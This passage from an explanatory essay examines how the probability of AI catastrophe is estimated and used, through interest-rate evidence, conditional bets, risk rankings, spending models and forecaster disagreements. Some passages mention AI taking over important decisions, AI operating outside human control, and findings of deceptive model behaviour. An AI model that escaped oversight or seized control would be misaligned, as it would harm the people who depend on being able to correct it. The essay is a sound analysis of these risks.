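*No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* raises a different objection to the argument. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect public information.) Its example is an asset that pays $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. By then its owner will be dead or so rich that $100 doesn't matter, so nobody will want it the day before, or the day before that. Well-informed investors therefore can't profit from what they know, and interest rates will move only if tens of millions of ordinary savers change their plans. On this view, interest rates reflect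 the expectations of the upper middle class more than those of experts.

Chow and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They accept that betting on higher rates pays only if the market prices in the risk before the catastrophe, but they think ruling this out requires both a sudden takeover and a lot of doubt about financial markets. Carl makes the more practical objection that investors who expect powerful AI have made a lot of money from companies such as Nvidia, partly because they give some weight to futures where property still matters. He also says he knows from talking to investors that most of them don't expect AGI soon. If so, their low expectations explain the low rates, but are only as reliable as their understanding of AI.

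Other critics question whether expectations about AI raise interest rates at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers more than one thing. Chow and colleagues' academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), allows for one case where the kind of growth matters. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, they may still want to save even though they expect to be richer, and only the fear of extinction would raise rates. According to Blockworks, one paper by the economist Caleb Maresca predicts that a race to invest in AI will drive rates up, while another predicts a risk-free rate near zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%.

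The most direct test so far, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), tracked US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Puzzlingly, long-term yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that coincided with Metaculus forecasters expecting general AI sooner.

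In the simplest model, the average release corresponds to a drop of about 0.1 percentage points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, either extinction or the end of scarcity. The same fall in yields could mean that investors expect slower growth in consumption. Taken literally, the first interpretation implies that faster AI progress made investors less worried about extinction or less hopeful of abundance. Andrews and Farboodi think the effect is large enough to consider other explanations. One, proposed by Lustig, Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that good news about AI makes government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to an earlier version of the study, further complicates the interpretation because it found that yields fell around releases of closed models but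 rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

This work gives people who expect catastrophe within a few years some reason to doubt their forecast, provided they trust the market's judgment about AI, but no comparable reason to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10%.

### Called-off bets and nearer targets

Critics who prefer conditional probabilities can bet on those as well. In a *called-off bet*, both sides get their stakes back if the condition fails. The simplest example uses a die. You pay for a contract that gives you $1 if the die lands on 4, 5 or 6, but you get your money back if it lands on 1. The fair price q has to equal what you expect to receive, which is a half chance of $1 plus a one-sixth chance of a refund:

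q = 1/2 + q/6, so q = 0.60

Suppose a bet pays $1 if a die lands on 4, 5 or 6, and both sides call it off if the die lands on 1. Its fair price is 60 cents, because the chance of rolling 4, 5 or 6 given that the roll isn't a 1 is three out of five. Similarly, if a bet pays $1 in a catastrophe and both sides call it off unless governments sign a treaty, its fair price in dollars is P(catastrophe | treaty).

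Called-off bets can even expose an inconsistent unconditional estimate. Suppose someone gives a disaster with survivors, such as ten million deaths, a 1% chance with a treaty and 11% without one, but 15% overall. They should be willing to pay 15 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the disaster happens. They should also be willing to sell the same contract for 1 cent, with the sale called off if there is no treaty, and for 11 cents, with the sale called off if there is one. An opponent who takes the other side of all three bets gains 14 cents if there is a treaty and 4 cents if there isn't, whether or not the disaster happens. If it does happen, the payouts cancel because exactly one of the two conditional sales still stands.

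Called-off bets on extinction have the same problem as ordinary ones, because the winner can't collect. They also settle less often. If the treaty has a 10% chance of being signed, the bet is called off nine times out of ten, and the two sides have tied up their money without learning anything about the risk with a treaty. Even a perfect price would reflect the treaty's effect along with everything else that differs when governments sign treaties.

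Yudkowsky came close to making a conditional bet in 2008. A commenter under Caplan's announcement says he paid Yudkowsky $10 and will get $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates an unaligned superintelligence and the world survives. But Yudkowsky also keeps the $10 if nobody ever builds one. Ignoring interest, the bet is worth taking for him if he thinks there is less than a 1% chance that someone builds one and the world survives. He could think that because an unaligned superintelligence is almost certain to kill us, or because one will probably never exist. Returning the $10 if nobody ever built one would have removed that ambiguity.

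Bets on nearer events avoid most of these problems, because the result comes soon and both bettors expect to be alive for it. For example, someone on the Effective Altruism Forum announced a $2,000 bet with the superforecaster David Manheim that US unemployment in 2027 would be lower than 8%. People could also bet on whether an AI system will operate on its own outside human control by 2030, or on how many deaths AI will cause in a given year. They can make many such bets, at different odds, without a special contract for the end of the world.

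Such bets probably reveal more about someone's beliefs than a prepaid extinction bet or a called-off one, but only about the steps they bet on. The forecaster who promised to lower their p(doom) to 8% if AI hasn't run a large research project alone by the end of 2028 can bet on the 25% chance they give that milestone, but not on whether 8% is right. The unemployment bet would be no use to a pessimist who expects AI to kill everyone before it takes many jobs.

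## Comparing AI with other risks and deciding what to spend

A foundation that wants to prevent global disasters has to decide how much of its money goes to AI and how much to pandemics, nuclear weapons or asteroids. Experts on these dangers count different things, such as infections, warheads and near-Earth objects, which can't be compared directly. The foundation can compare probabilities, provided they all refer to the same outcome over the same years. Of all the uses that defenders propose for an unconditional probability of AI catastrophe, this comparison depends on it most, but the foundation needs more than that probability to set a budget.

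### Ord's list

The best-known comparison is in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which estimates the chance that each danger causes an *existential catastrophe* in the next hundred years. Ord defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse that people never recover from, or a permanent dystopia. The last column shows the reduction in risk, in percentage points, from cutting each danger by one hundredth.

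| Danger | Ord's estimate | Points removed by a cut of one hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.033 |
| Unforeseen dangers from human activity | 1 in 30 | 0.033 |
| Other dangers from human activity, such as nanotechnology | 1 in 50 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 |
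| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 |
| Asteroids | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| All dangers together | 1 in 6 | |

Ord tells readers not to take his figures as precise or completely objective. He intends them to show the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times higher or lower. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA questions whether that range is wide enough and suggests that some figures could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 50. Ord's 10% figure for AI can't be too low by that much, since ten times 10% is 100%, but it could be far too high.

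MichaelA also can't tell what "unaligned AI" covers. It might mean only an AI that seizes power for its own ends, or it might also include an AI that obeys a tyrant or a harmless-looking system that upsets the nuclear balance. If Ord meant only the first kind, his total for AI should be higher than 10%. A donor needs to know whether a nuclear war provoked by AI belongs in the AI row or the nuclear one.

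Ord returned to the subject about four years later in a talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen. He thinks the risk from nuclear war has risen, because Russia invaded Ukraine and the nuclear powers will probably start building up their arsenals again. His view of pandemic risk after Covid is mixed, because scientists produced vaccines within a year but health institutions performed worse than he had expected. On AI, he finds it somewhat reassuring that language models aren't inherently agents and have read a vast amount about human values. He is more worried about the race to build advanced AI, which the world's largest companies have now joined.

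### One hundredth of 10%

Suppose a programme cuts the AI risk by one hundredth, from 10% to 9.9%. That reduction of 0.1 percentage points is a thousand times the 0.0001 points removed by eliminating the asteroid risk altogether. If either catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive today, the AI programme would save eight million lives on average, and eliminating the asteroid risk would save 8,000.

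This comparison doesn't require an accurate estimate of AI risk. If Ord's AI figure is three times too high and his asteroid figure three times too low, the AI programme still does 111 times as much good. If only the AI figure is wrong, and it is 50 times too high, the programme does 20 times as much good.

AI and engineered pandemics are much harder to rank. The same two errors would put AI at 3.3% and engineered pandemics at 10%, which reverses their order. So a donor can use Ord's numbers to conclude that a small improvement in AI safety beats a perfect asteroid defence, but not to decide whether AI deserves more money than biosecurity.

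A donor would learn less from a ranking of the dangers without numbers. On Ord's figures, cutting AI risk by one hundredth does as much good as ending the existential risk from nuclear war. A donor who knew only that AI is the more dangerous of the two couldn't work that out. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's thread suggests that an adequate AI policy would bring the risk down to about the background risk of nuclear war, which by Ord's estimates means a hundredfold cut.

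### What the money changes

The foundation doesn't know what it would cost to remove one hundredth of the AI risk, though. It needs to know how much a particular grant would reduce the risk. If the unconditional probability of catastrophe is p and the grant removes a fraction f of that risk, the benefit is p × f. Since f can't exceed 1, the benefit can't exceed p.

The probability of a catastrophe limits how far any programme can lower that probability, so a low figure can rule a programme out. If the risk of nuclear war is 0.1%, no new disarmament programme can reduce it by more than 0.1 percentage points. But a high probability doesn't show that a programme does any good. A pessimist might put the risk of AI catastrophe at 99% and think a research grant would remove one ten-thousandth of it, while an optimist might put the risk at 2% and think the grant would remove a tenth. The pessimist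 then expects the grant to reduce the risk by about 0.01 points and the optimist by 0.2, so the optimist has about twenty times as much reason to fund it.

MichaelA points out that Ord's list covers the scale of each danger but not how easily people can reduce it, how many are already trying, or whether there are good projects to fund. Ord puts the risk from unforeseen dangers at 1 in 30, over thirty times his figure for nuclear war, but it's hard to design a project to prevent a danger nobody has foreseen. MichaelA tentatively suggests spending more on general preparation, such as improving how institutions make decisions.

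The ceiling also applies only to work beyond what the speaker already expects. The person in the first section gives a halting treaty a 90% chance and therefore puts the total risk at 2%. If the treaty's campaigners lost their funding and its chance fell to 10%, the total risk would rise to 10%. Continuing to fund the campaign would prevent that eight-point increase, which is four times the person's p(doom). A funder who saw only the 2% might conclude that the campaign had little left to achieve.

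Ord attributes the fall in climate risk partly to action and partly to learning. People cut emissions below what business as usual would have produced, and scientists now think it less likely that the climate is extremely sensitive to carbon. Both lower the estimate, but only the emissions cuts made the world safer. A donor who judges AI safety grants by whether p(doom) fell afterwards could therefore reward grantees for favorable evidence that would have emerged anyway.

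A reply in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, apparently by Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, called it "crazy" never to give a bottom line. The writer thinks "What's your P(AI takeover)" is a reasonable question, but doesn't use the answer to choose projects. To choose them, he mostly wants to know the chance of a bad outcome given particular facts about how misaligned AI systems are and what precautions their developer takes. He also considers forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive more useful than the overall probability, because that probability is derived from the things a decision depends on.

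Suppose there's a 20% chance that a careful company builds the first very powerful AI, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does, and an 80% chance that a rushed company does, with a 30% risk. The unconditional risk is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. A donor is choosing between two projects. The first would cut the careful company's risk from 10% to 4%, and the second would cut the rushed company's risk from 30% to 28%. The donor should fund the second because it lowers the unconditional risk by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 percentage points, while the first lowers it by only 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, even though its cut to one company's risk is three times as large. The donor doesn't need the 26% figure to make this choice, but does need to estimate how likely each company is to build the AI first.

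### Jones: how much of GDP?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) tries to turn a risk estimate into a budget. Jones starts from the *value of a statistical life*, the amount a government will pay to prevent one death when nobody knows whose death it will be. US agencies use about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. If the danger arrives in ten to twenty years, that comes to 5–10% of income each year. This figure doesn't account for whether the spending works.

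His model makes that allowance. In the main version:

1. AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now if nobody spends anything on reducing it.
2. Money can remove at most half of that risk.
3. Spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
4. People care about their own lives and give no weight to future generations.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones changes one assumption at a time.

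| Change to the main version | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's | 29.5% |

Quadrupling the risk from 0.5% to 2% nearly triples the budget. For a 10% risk, the latest AI Impacts median, Jones's equation gives a budget of about 40% of GDP. That is less than five times the budget for a 0.5% risk, though the risk is twenty times as high. The budget grows more slowly than the risk because each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before and is a greater sacrifice. The assumptions about whether spending reduces the risk matter about as much as the probability, but people have debated them far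 less in public.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. When he drew the risk from a range of 0% to 2%, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. When he allowed risks up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%.

Jones compares his results with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP. He admits that the analogy is limited and that nobody thinks the 4% was optimal. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, calls the paper "admirably bold" and its analysis transparent, but stresses the huge uncertainty about its inputs. Jones tells Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

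The third assumption is probably the weakest input. It implies that spending 0.1% of US GDP for one year, about $29 billion, would remove only 0.07% of the removable risk, which is a poor return for the first money spent on a problem. If early spending works better than this, it is justified at lower levels of risk than the model implies.

Jones's 1% also differs from a p(doom) because it is the risk if companies build advanced AI and nobody spends anything to make it safer. A person's p(doom) already accounts for the chance that AI stalls and for the safety work they expect others to do, so putting it straight into Jones's formula gives too small a budget.

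### *The Economics of p(doom)*

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, split the number into four steps. First, AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task arrives within some chosen period (p₁). It takes over the important decisions (p₂). Its goals are then either misaligned from the start (p₃) or aligned at first but impossible to correct when something later goes wrong (p₄). Either kind of failure leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment, so:

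p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the total is 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. If AI is certain to arrive but has a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of misalignment and a 50% chance of being uncorrectable, the total is 0.09 + 0.105, or about 20%. The totals nearly match, but someone with the first set of estimates thinks such AI may well not come, while someone with the second thinks people will probably keep control of it. Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities, so they made up sets of estimates that reproduce well-known people's totals, and they warn readers not to attribute these estimates to those people.

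They also describe how a takeover could go wrong without the AI being hostile. An AI might maximise a measure of human welfare that leaves out fresh water or oxygen, or one that includes something lethal. It might ignore the side effects of very fast growth. It might also stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

Next they ask how much of this risk an imaginary planner who wants the best for humanity would accept in exchange for faster growth. Consumption grows at 1.75% a year without a takeover and at 30% with a successful one. If W₀ is total welfare without a takeover and W₁ is total welfare with a successful one, the planner accepts a chance p₃ of immediate extinction as long as (1 − p₃) × W₁ is at least W₀. The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁.

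The answer depends enormously on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. These figures discount future welfare at 3% a year.

| θ | Largest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (their preferred value) | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When θ is above 1, there's a limit to how good life can get however rich people become, so growth can't make up for much danger. But the figures also imply that people today consume about 47,000 times what they need to stay alive. With θ at 1.5, that already puts them within half a per cent of the limit, so growth can add almost nothing. If the ratio were 50, the acceptable risk under the same equation would be 8.8% instead of 0.28%. Many published p(doom)s lie between those two figures, so 0.28% is unsuitable as a safety standard.

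Growiec and Prettner then ask what the planner would pay to remove the risk entirely, setting θ to 1 to keep the answer low. Suppose a takeover brings a 10% chance of immediate extinction and another 10% chance that an initially friendly AI causes extinction fifty years later. The planner would give up 94% of consumption every year, forever. If both chances are 1%, the planner would give up 25%. Raising both probabilities tenfold therefore raises the share given up almost fourfold.

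These are prices for something that nobody sells, and like p itself, they cap the value of safety work without showing that any particular work succeeds. Growiec and Prettner nevertheless conclude that the world is spending far too little. They say this holds even for the very low estimate of Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and sceptic, because a planner facing 1% and 1% would still pay at least a tenth of consumption.

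That argument treats a conditional probability as an unconditional one. Both 1% figures apply only if a takeover has happened. In the set of probabilities that Growiec and Prettner made up to match LeCun's view, the chance of AI arriving and taking over is only 0.5%, which is how they get a p(doom) of 0.01%. Including that 0.5% chance cuts the price from 25% of consumption to about 0.14%. In the United States, that is still around $27 billion a year, compared with the roughly $50 million that they say was spent worldwide on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Their conclusion may well still hold after this correction, but by a much smaller margin, and only if the spending would reduce the risk.

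### Finding the break-even point

A government doesn't have to settle on one probability before it acts. It can work out the probability at which a policy starts to pay for itself, then check whether the credible estimates all fall on the same side. This is *break-even analysis*. For a programme that costs K and removes a fraction f of the risk of extinction, the break-even probability is:

p* = K / (f × number of people × value of a life)

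The lives at stake in the United States alone are worth $3,400 trillion, at $10 million for each of 340 million people. Suppose one programme costs $1 billion and removes a hundredth of the risk of extinction by 2050. It breaks even if the probability of extinction by then is $1 billion / (0.01 × $3,400 trillion), or about 0.003%. Another programme costs $10 billion and removes only a thousandth of the risk, so it breaks even at a probability of about 0.3%.

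In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2050 was 0.03% and the AI experts' was 1.1%. Both are well above 0.003%, so both groups could support the first programme despite their disagreement, provided they accepted that it would remove a hundredth of the risk. Their disagreement does affect the decision on the second programme, which is worth its cost on the experts' figure but not on the superforecasters'.

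Under the main assumptions of Jones's model, the best budget is zero if the risk is below about 0.24%, or about 0.2% if the danger is twenty years away instead of ten. The two groups' estimates again fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so a superforecaster who accepted the rest of the model would spend nothing, while an AI expert would spend a large share of GDP.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that these probabilities are too unreliable for policy is weaker against break-even analysis, because a government only has to know whether the risk is above or below the break-even point. But that point depends on f, the fraction of the risk a programme removes. If the first programme removed a ten-thousandth of the risk instead of a hundredth, its break-even point would rise from 0.003% to 0.3%. A government deciding whether to fund the programme should therefore ask its advisers about f at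 least as much as about p(doom).

The same calculation can show what probability a funding decision implies, even when officials refuse to state one. A government that values lives at $10 million, believes the first programme would remove a hundredth of the risk, and still refuses to fund it is acting as if the risk were below 0.003%. Officials may have good reasons for thinking the risk is that low.

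### When small probabilities swamp everything

The Cosmos Institute essay objects that in calculations like these, even a tiny probability multiplied by the stakes of extinction can outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises such an enormous reward that handing over your wallet seems to have positive expected value.

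The objection is strongest against calculations that include future people. Suppose a trillion people will live if humanity survives. A project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion then saves a thousand lives on average, so by this calculation it is better than a hospital that will certainly save 900. But nobody can tell whether a project lowers the risk by one in a billion, lowers it by one in a trillion, or slightly raises it, and the choice between the project and the hospital depends on which is true.

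A 10% chance of catastrophe is far higher than the chance that Pascal's mugger will keep his promise, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because an individual donor may change the risk by only one part in a billion. The tiny number is then f, the fraction of the risk that the spending removes. The problem is less serious for a government or a large foundation whose programme might plausibly remove a hundredth of the risk.

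Leaving future generations out of the calculation helps more, because the argument can then come out against spending and so is not a mugging. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley point out that one prominent argument from future generations implies that people alive today should accept extreme sacrifices to reduce the risk, which no democratic government could adopt as policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. If only today's eight billion people count, reducing the risk by one in a billion saves eight lives on average, and the hospital is clearly the better choice. Jones's model also counts only living people, and its optimal spending is zero if the risk is 0.1%.

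Stating a probability can even keep the stakes of extinction from swamping every other consideration. A campaigner who says only that extinction would be infinitely bad and that we can't rule it out can use that argument for any expense. Once they state how likely extinction is and how much their proposal would reduce that probability, people can compare the proposal with others and reject it.

### Budgets without a headline number

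The Cosmos Institute essay also points out that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a single estimate of the chance of the next pandemic. It recommends that institutions manage AI risk the same way, by funding several approaches at once, starting with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, agreeing in advance which observed harms will trigger action, and asking for results before paying for more.

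This is good advice for running a programme, and much of it would still apply if everyone agreed on p(doom), but it doesn't settle how large the programme should be. The essay concedes that findings about deceptive behaviour in AI models aren't enough by themselves to decide how much to spend on alignment and how much on pandemic preparedness. Pandemic planners also have past outbreaks to work from, so they can do without an overall probability more easily than people planning for something that has never happened.

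Pandemic preparedness is not an obvious success either. Ord reports that many people in biosecurity expected governments to be overcautious for a while after Covid and then lose interest. Instead, he found British spending on defence against future pandemics disappointing from the start, and American spending even worse. A published probability might not have changed that, but this record is poor evidence that institutions manage well without one.

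### Could scenarios or conditional probabilities rank causes?

A scenario can help a donor find projects. Someone who reads the Production Web story, in which companies hand one decision after another to software, may think of a rule that keeps people in charge of certain purchases. An equally detailed story about an asteroid would bring better telescopes to mind. But a donor can't tell from either story which project should get the first million dollars, and one who chooses by vividness will fund work on whichever danger has been written about more skillfully.

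Conditional probabilities describe what actions do, but they can rank causes badly when the donor ignores how likely the conditions are. Suppose that the chance of a giant asteroid strike this century is two in a million and that a strike has a 50% chance of ending humanity, which gives Ord's estimate of a one-in-a-million risk. A network of shelters would lower the 50% to 20%, and a treaty on AI would lower the risk from AI from 11% to 1%. The shelters would look better than the treaty on the conditional numbers alone, because 30 percentage points is a larger reduction than ten.

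Suppose the donor can pay either for the shelters or for a campaign that raises the treaty's chance by one percentage point. The shelters would remove 0.000002 × 30 = 0.00006 points from the total risk. The campaign would remove 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points, over 1,600 times as much.

One kind of conditional probability could be enough to rank causes. If the donor could estimate the chance of catastrophe if they fund the campaign and the chance if they fund the shelters, they could choose the option with the lower chance. This may be what Yudkowsky has in mind when he asks for "action-conditional doom". Each estimate is conditional only on the donor's own decision, so it has to average over treaties, companies and asteroids, just as an unconditional probability does. A donor who can make such estimates directly doesn't need a separate p(doom). Most donors can't, so they have to start from a rough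 size for each danger and a guess at how much of it their money would remove.

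## Finding where people disagree

Two trustees of a foundation who both call AI "a serious concern" might argue about grants for years without realising how much they disagree about the risk. Asking each for a probability of catastrophe often reveals this in seconds. But two people can give the same probability for opposite reasons, and identifying disagreements has so far done little to resolve them.

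### What a quick answer reveals

Liron Shapira asks guests "What's your P(doom)?" in a regular segment of Doom Debates. He sees little point in arguing over figures between 10% and 90%, but more than a third of his guests don't accept that range. Some give a figure like 0.1%, and others get stuck on whether such an event can have a probability.

Shapira estimates that the answer carries only about one bit of information, which is what you learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. His estimate is about right if one guest in three falls outside the range, since finding out whether a particular guest does then provides 0.92 bits on average (−⅓ log₂ ⅓ − ⅔ log₂ ⅔). He wants to learn this early because he thinks it explains much of what a guest later says about policy.

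Shapira's main example is a debate he hosted in November 2025. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, wants to ban building superintelligence until its developers can control it. Dean Ball, who helped draft the US government's AI Action Plan, opposes such a ban. More than an hour in, after they had argued about whether AI needs a regulator like the one that approves medicines, Shapira asked each for his p(doom). Ball said "0.01% or something like that" and Tegmark said over 90%.

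Ball suspected that the big AI companies wouldn't release a model that seemed able to overthrow the government. Tegmark replied that the makers of the drug thalidomide wouldn't have released it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects. They disagreed about whether a company would notice the danger in time, a much narrower question than whether AI needs a regulator.

Shapira concluded that the two men's policy recommendations were "totally downstream" of their probabilities, and that they would propose similar policies if they agreed on 25% or 40%. That is doubtful, because Ball could put the risk of an AI takeover at 25% and still oppose a licensing regime for other reasons. He argued that licensing might make AI less safe, and he thinks it would raise the chance of his own nightmare, a tyranny run by the few people who control the technology.

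Both numbers were also conditional. Shapira had asked Ball what would happen with no additional regulation, and Tegmark later explained that his 90% assumed no regulation. He called himself "quite optimistic" overall, because he doesn't think China will allow a race to build something nobody can control. As an invented example, suppose he saw an 80% chance of rules that hold the risk to 2%. His unconditional probability would be 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.196, or about 20%. Had he given only that number, listeners would still have noticed the gap between him and Ball, but they would have badly underestimated how dangerous he thinks an unregulated race is.

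Mikhail Samin, who runs two small AI safety nonprofits, makes a more limited claim in *In partial defence of p(doom)* (2026). He might ask someone who works at a leading AI company for their probability of AI catastrophe. If the answer is below 1%, he sometimes explains the basic arguments. If it is 80%, he would rather discuss what a person in that job ought to do.

Samin thinks an unconditional probability of AI catastrophe isn't very useful between two people who already know the arguments. He thinks they should discuss how the world might survive and how likely particular events are. With everyone else, the number starts a conversation, because people naturally ask why. He also tells newcomers that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, has put the chance of extinction above 50%. He expects them to look at the arguments, not to adopt Hinton's figure.

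Samin's way of sorting people can misjudge them, because a low p(doom) may reflect trust in governments rather than ignorance of the arguments. His own p(doom) is about 80%, and most of the other 20% comes from the chance that the US government stops everyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely. Someone who shared his view of the technology but was much more confident that the government would do this could answer below 1%.

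A LessWrong commenter who mostly dislikes p(doom) gave what may be the best argument for asking people for theirs. Many AI safety researchers are cheerful and never mention how much danger they think we are in, so people assume they are optimists. If you ask them how high the risk is, they say "high", which is too vague to help, since a climate scientist says the same about climate change. If you ask for their p(doom), they usually tell you, sometimes after complaining about the question, and some turn out to think we will most likely all die. They hadn't mentioned it earlier, either because they had already said it a dozen times or because they didn't want to sound like propagandists.

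This is one person's experience, but the benefit it describes doesn't depend on precision. A researcher who answered "more likely than not" would also have corrected the listener's impression, though people rarely say even that much unless asked for a figure.

### Two people who both say 20%

Suppose Ines and Omar both define doom as human extinction from superintelligence this century. Ines thinks superintelligence will almost certainly arrive and will probably go well. Omar thinks it probably won't arrive but would probably kill us if it did.

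| | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence arrives this century | 90% | 25% |
| Extinction if it arrives | 22% | 80% |
| p(doom) | 19.8% | 20% |
| Superintelligence arrives and we survive it | 70.2% | 5% |

Shapira's question would not reveal the disagreement between Ines and Omar, because both put p(doom) at about 20%. If a laboratory built a superintelligence tomorrow, Ines's estimate would rise to about 22% and Omar's to 80%.

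They would probably disagree about policy long before that. For either of them, a permanent ban would remove about 20 percentage points of risk. But Ines would also give up a 70% chance of a superintelligence that humanity survives, with whatever cures and wealth that brings, while Omar would give up only a 5% chance. He therefore has a far stronger reason to support the ban, although their p(doom)s are nearly identical.

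So equal answers don't show that two people agree, although different answers do show some disagreement if both people mean the same event and the same years. If Ines said 20% and a third person said 1%, they would have to differ about whether superintelligence arrives, what happens if it does, or both.

### Badges, herding and double counting

People can use someone's estimate to decide whether to ignore them. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a commenter complains that people with high estimates often say outright that you should stop listening to anyone with a low one, and that people with low estimates do the same to those with high ones. Each group then stops hearing from the people most likely to challenge it.

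Some defenders of the number come close to treating it as a badge. Shapira calls a figure like 0.1% crazy, and Samin suspects that a person below 1% may be "dumb in some ways". One reader told Shapira that sanity depends on how people form their beliefs, not on what they believe. Using the number as a badge does harm when people stop the discussion there, but Shapira invites guests he considers wrong and argues with them at length.

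Knowing the accepted figure can also pressure people to conform. Samin concedes that they may become unwilling to state, or even hold, an estimate far from it, which is one reason he doesn't think the term is worth spreading. He also mentions *Keynesian beauty contests*, in which people try to guess what everyone else will say instead of what is true.

When people keep their numbers to themselves, though, others may misjudge what they think. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, Karger and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Someone who has to guess what colleagues think can end up conforming to a consensus that doesn't exist. Collecting estimates anonymously, and publishing them only after everyone has answered, would correct such mistakes with less pressure to conform.

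Double counting is a more technical problem. Robins's 17.42%, for example, already gives 60% of the weight to the superforecasters' 0.88%. Suppose a journalist averages the two figures:

(17.42% + 0.88%) / 2 = 9.15%

This gives the superforecasters' view 80% of the weight and Robins's own reasoning 20%, though the journalist thinks it weights them equally. An equal average of the superforecasters' 0.88% and the 42.22% from Robins's own claims would have been 21.55%. When many people adjust their estimates to one another's, a few early or famous opinions can dominate an average that appears to summarise dozens of independent judgments.

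Robins avoids most of the harm by publishing both figures. Anyone else could do the same by giving one number based on their own reasoning and another that accounts for other people's views. The two numbers can differ widely. One LessWrong critic of p(doom) says his own model gives something like 100%, because he can't tell a detailed story in which superintelligence goes well, but that his estimate falls a lot once he allows for his own ignorance.

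That critic would rather ask people how they have changed their minds. He imagines a pessimist who starts at 99%, learns of a promising technique for aligning AI, and drops to 90%. The pessimist's odds of doom have fallen from 99:1 to 9:1, a factor of 11. A listener who started at 50% and found the technique equally convincing would drop to about 8%. If that listener had heard only the 90% figure, they would have raised their estimate instead.

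### Why months of argument changed so little

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts stated their numbers and exchanged reasons, but this didn't reduce their disagreement, even with prizes for persuasive explanations. The disagreement therefore didn't persist only because people hadn't noticed it. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if both groups had been weighing the evidence as ideal reasoners would.

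*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a smaller, more intensive follow-up study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts in relevant fields who were concerned about AI. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and the wider effective altruism community referred the concerned participants. The two groups read, forecast and debated for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

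Both groups estimated the probability of extinction, or of a collapse that left the human population tiny or destitute for at least a million years, beginning before 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even the five-point drop wasn't clearly a result of the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. In other words, they gave more weight to scenarios in which somebody acts on the risk.

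Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well, both during the project and afterwards. The project's results also count against Samin's rule of thumb, because the typical sceptic's estimate was far below 1% after two working weeks on the subject.

The participants then looked for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. To see how a crux can narrow a gap, suppose one person's estimate is 20%, another's is 1%, and both are waiting to see whether researchers make an alarming discovery about AI.

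1. The concerned person gives the discovery a 50% chance. She would go to 26% if it happened and to 14% if it didn't, which averages 20%.
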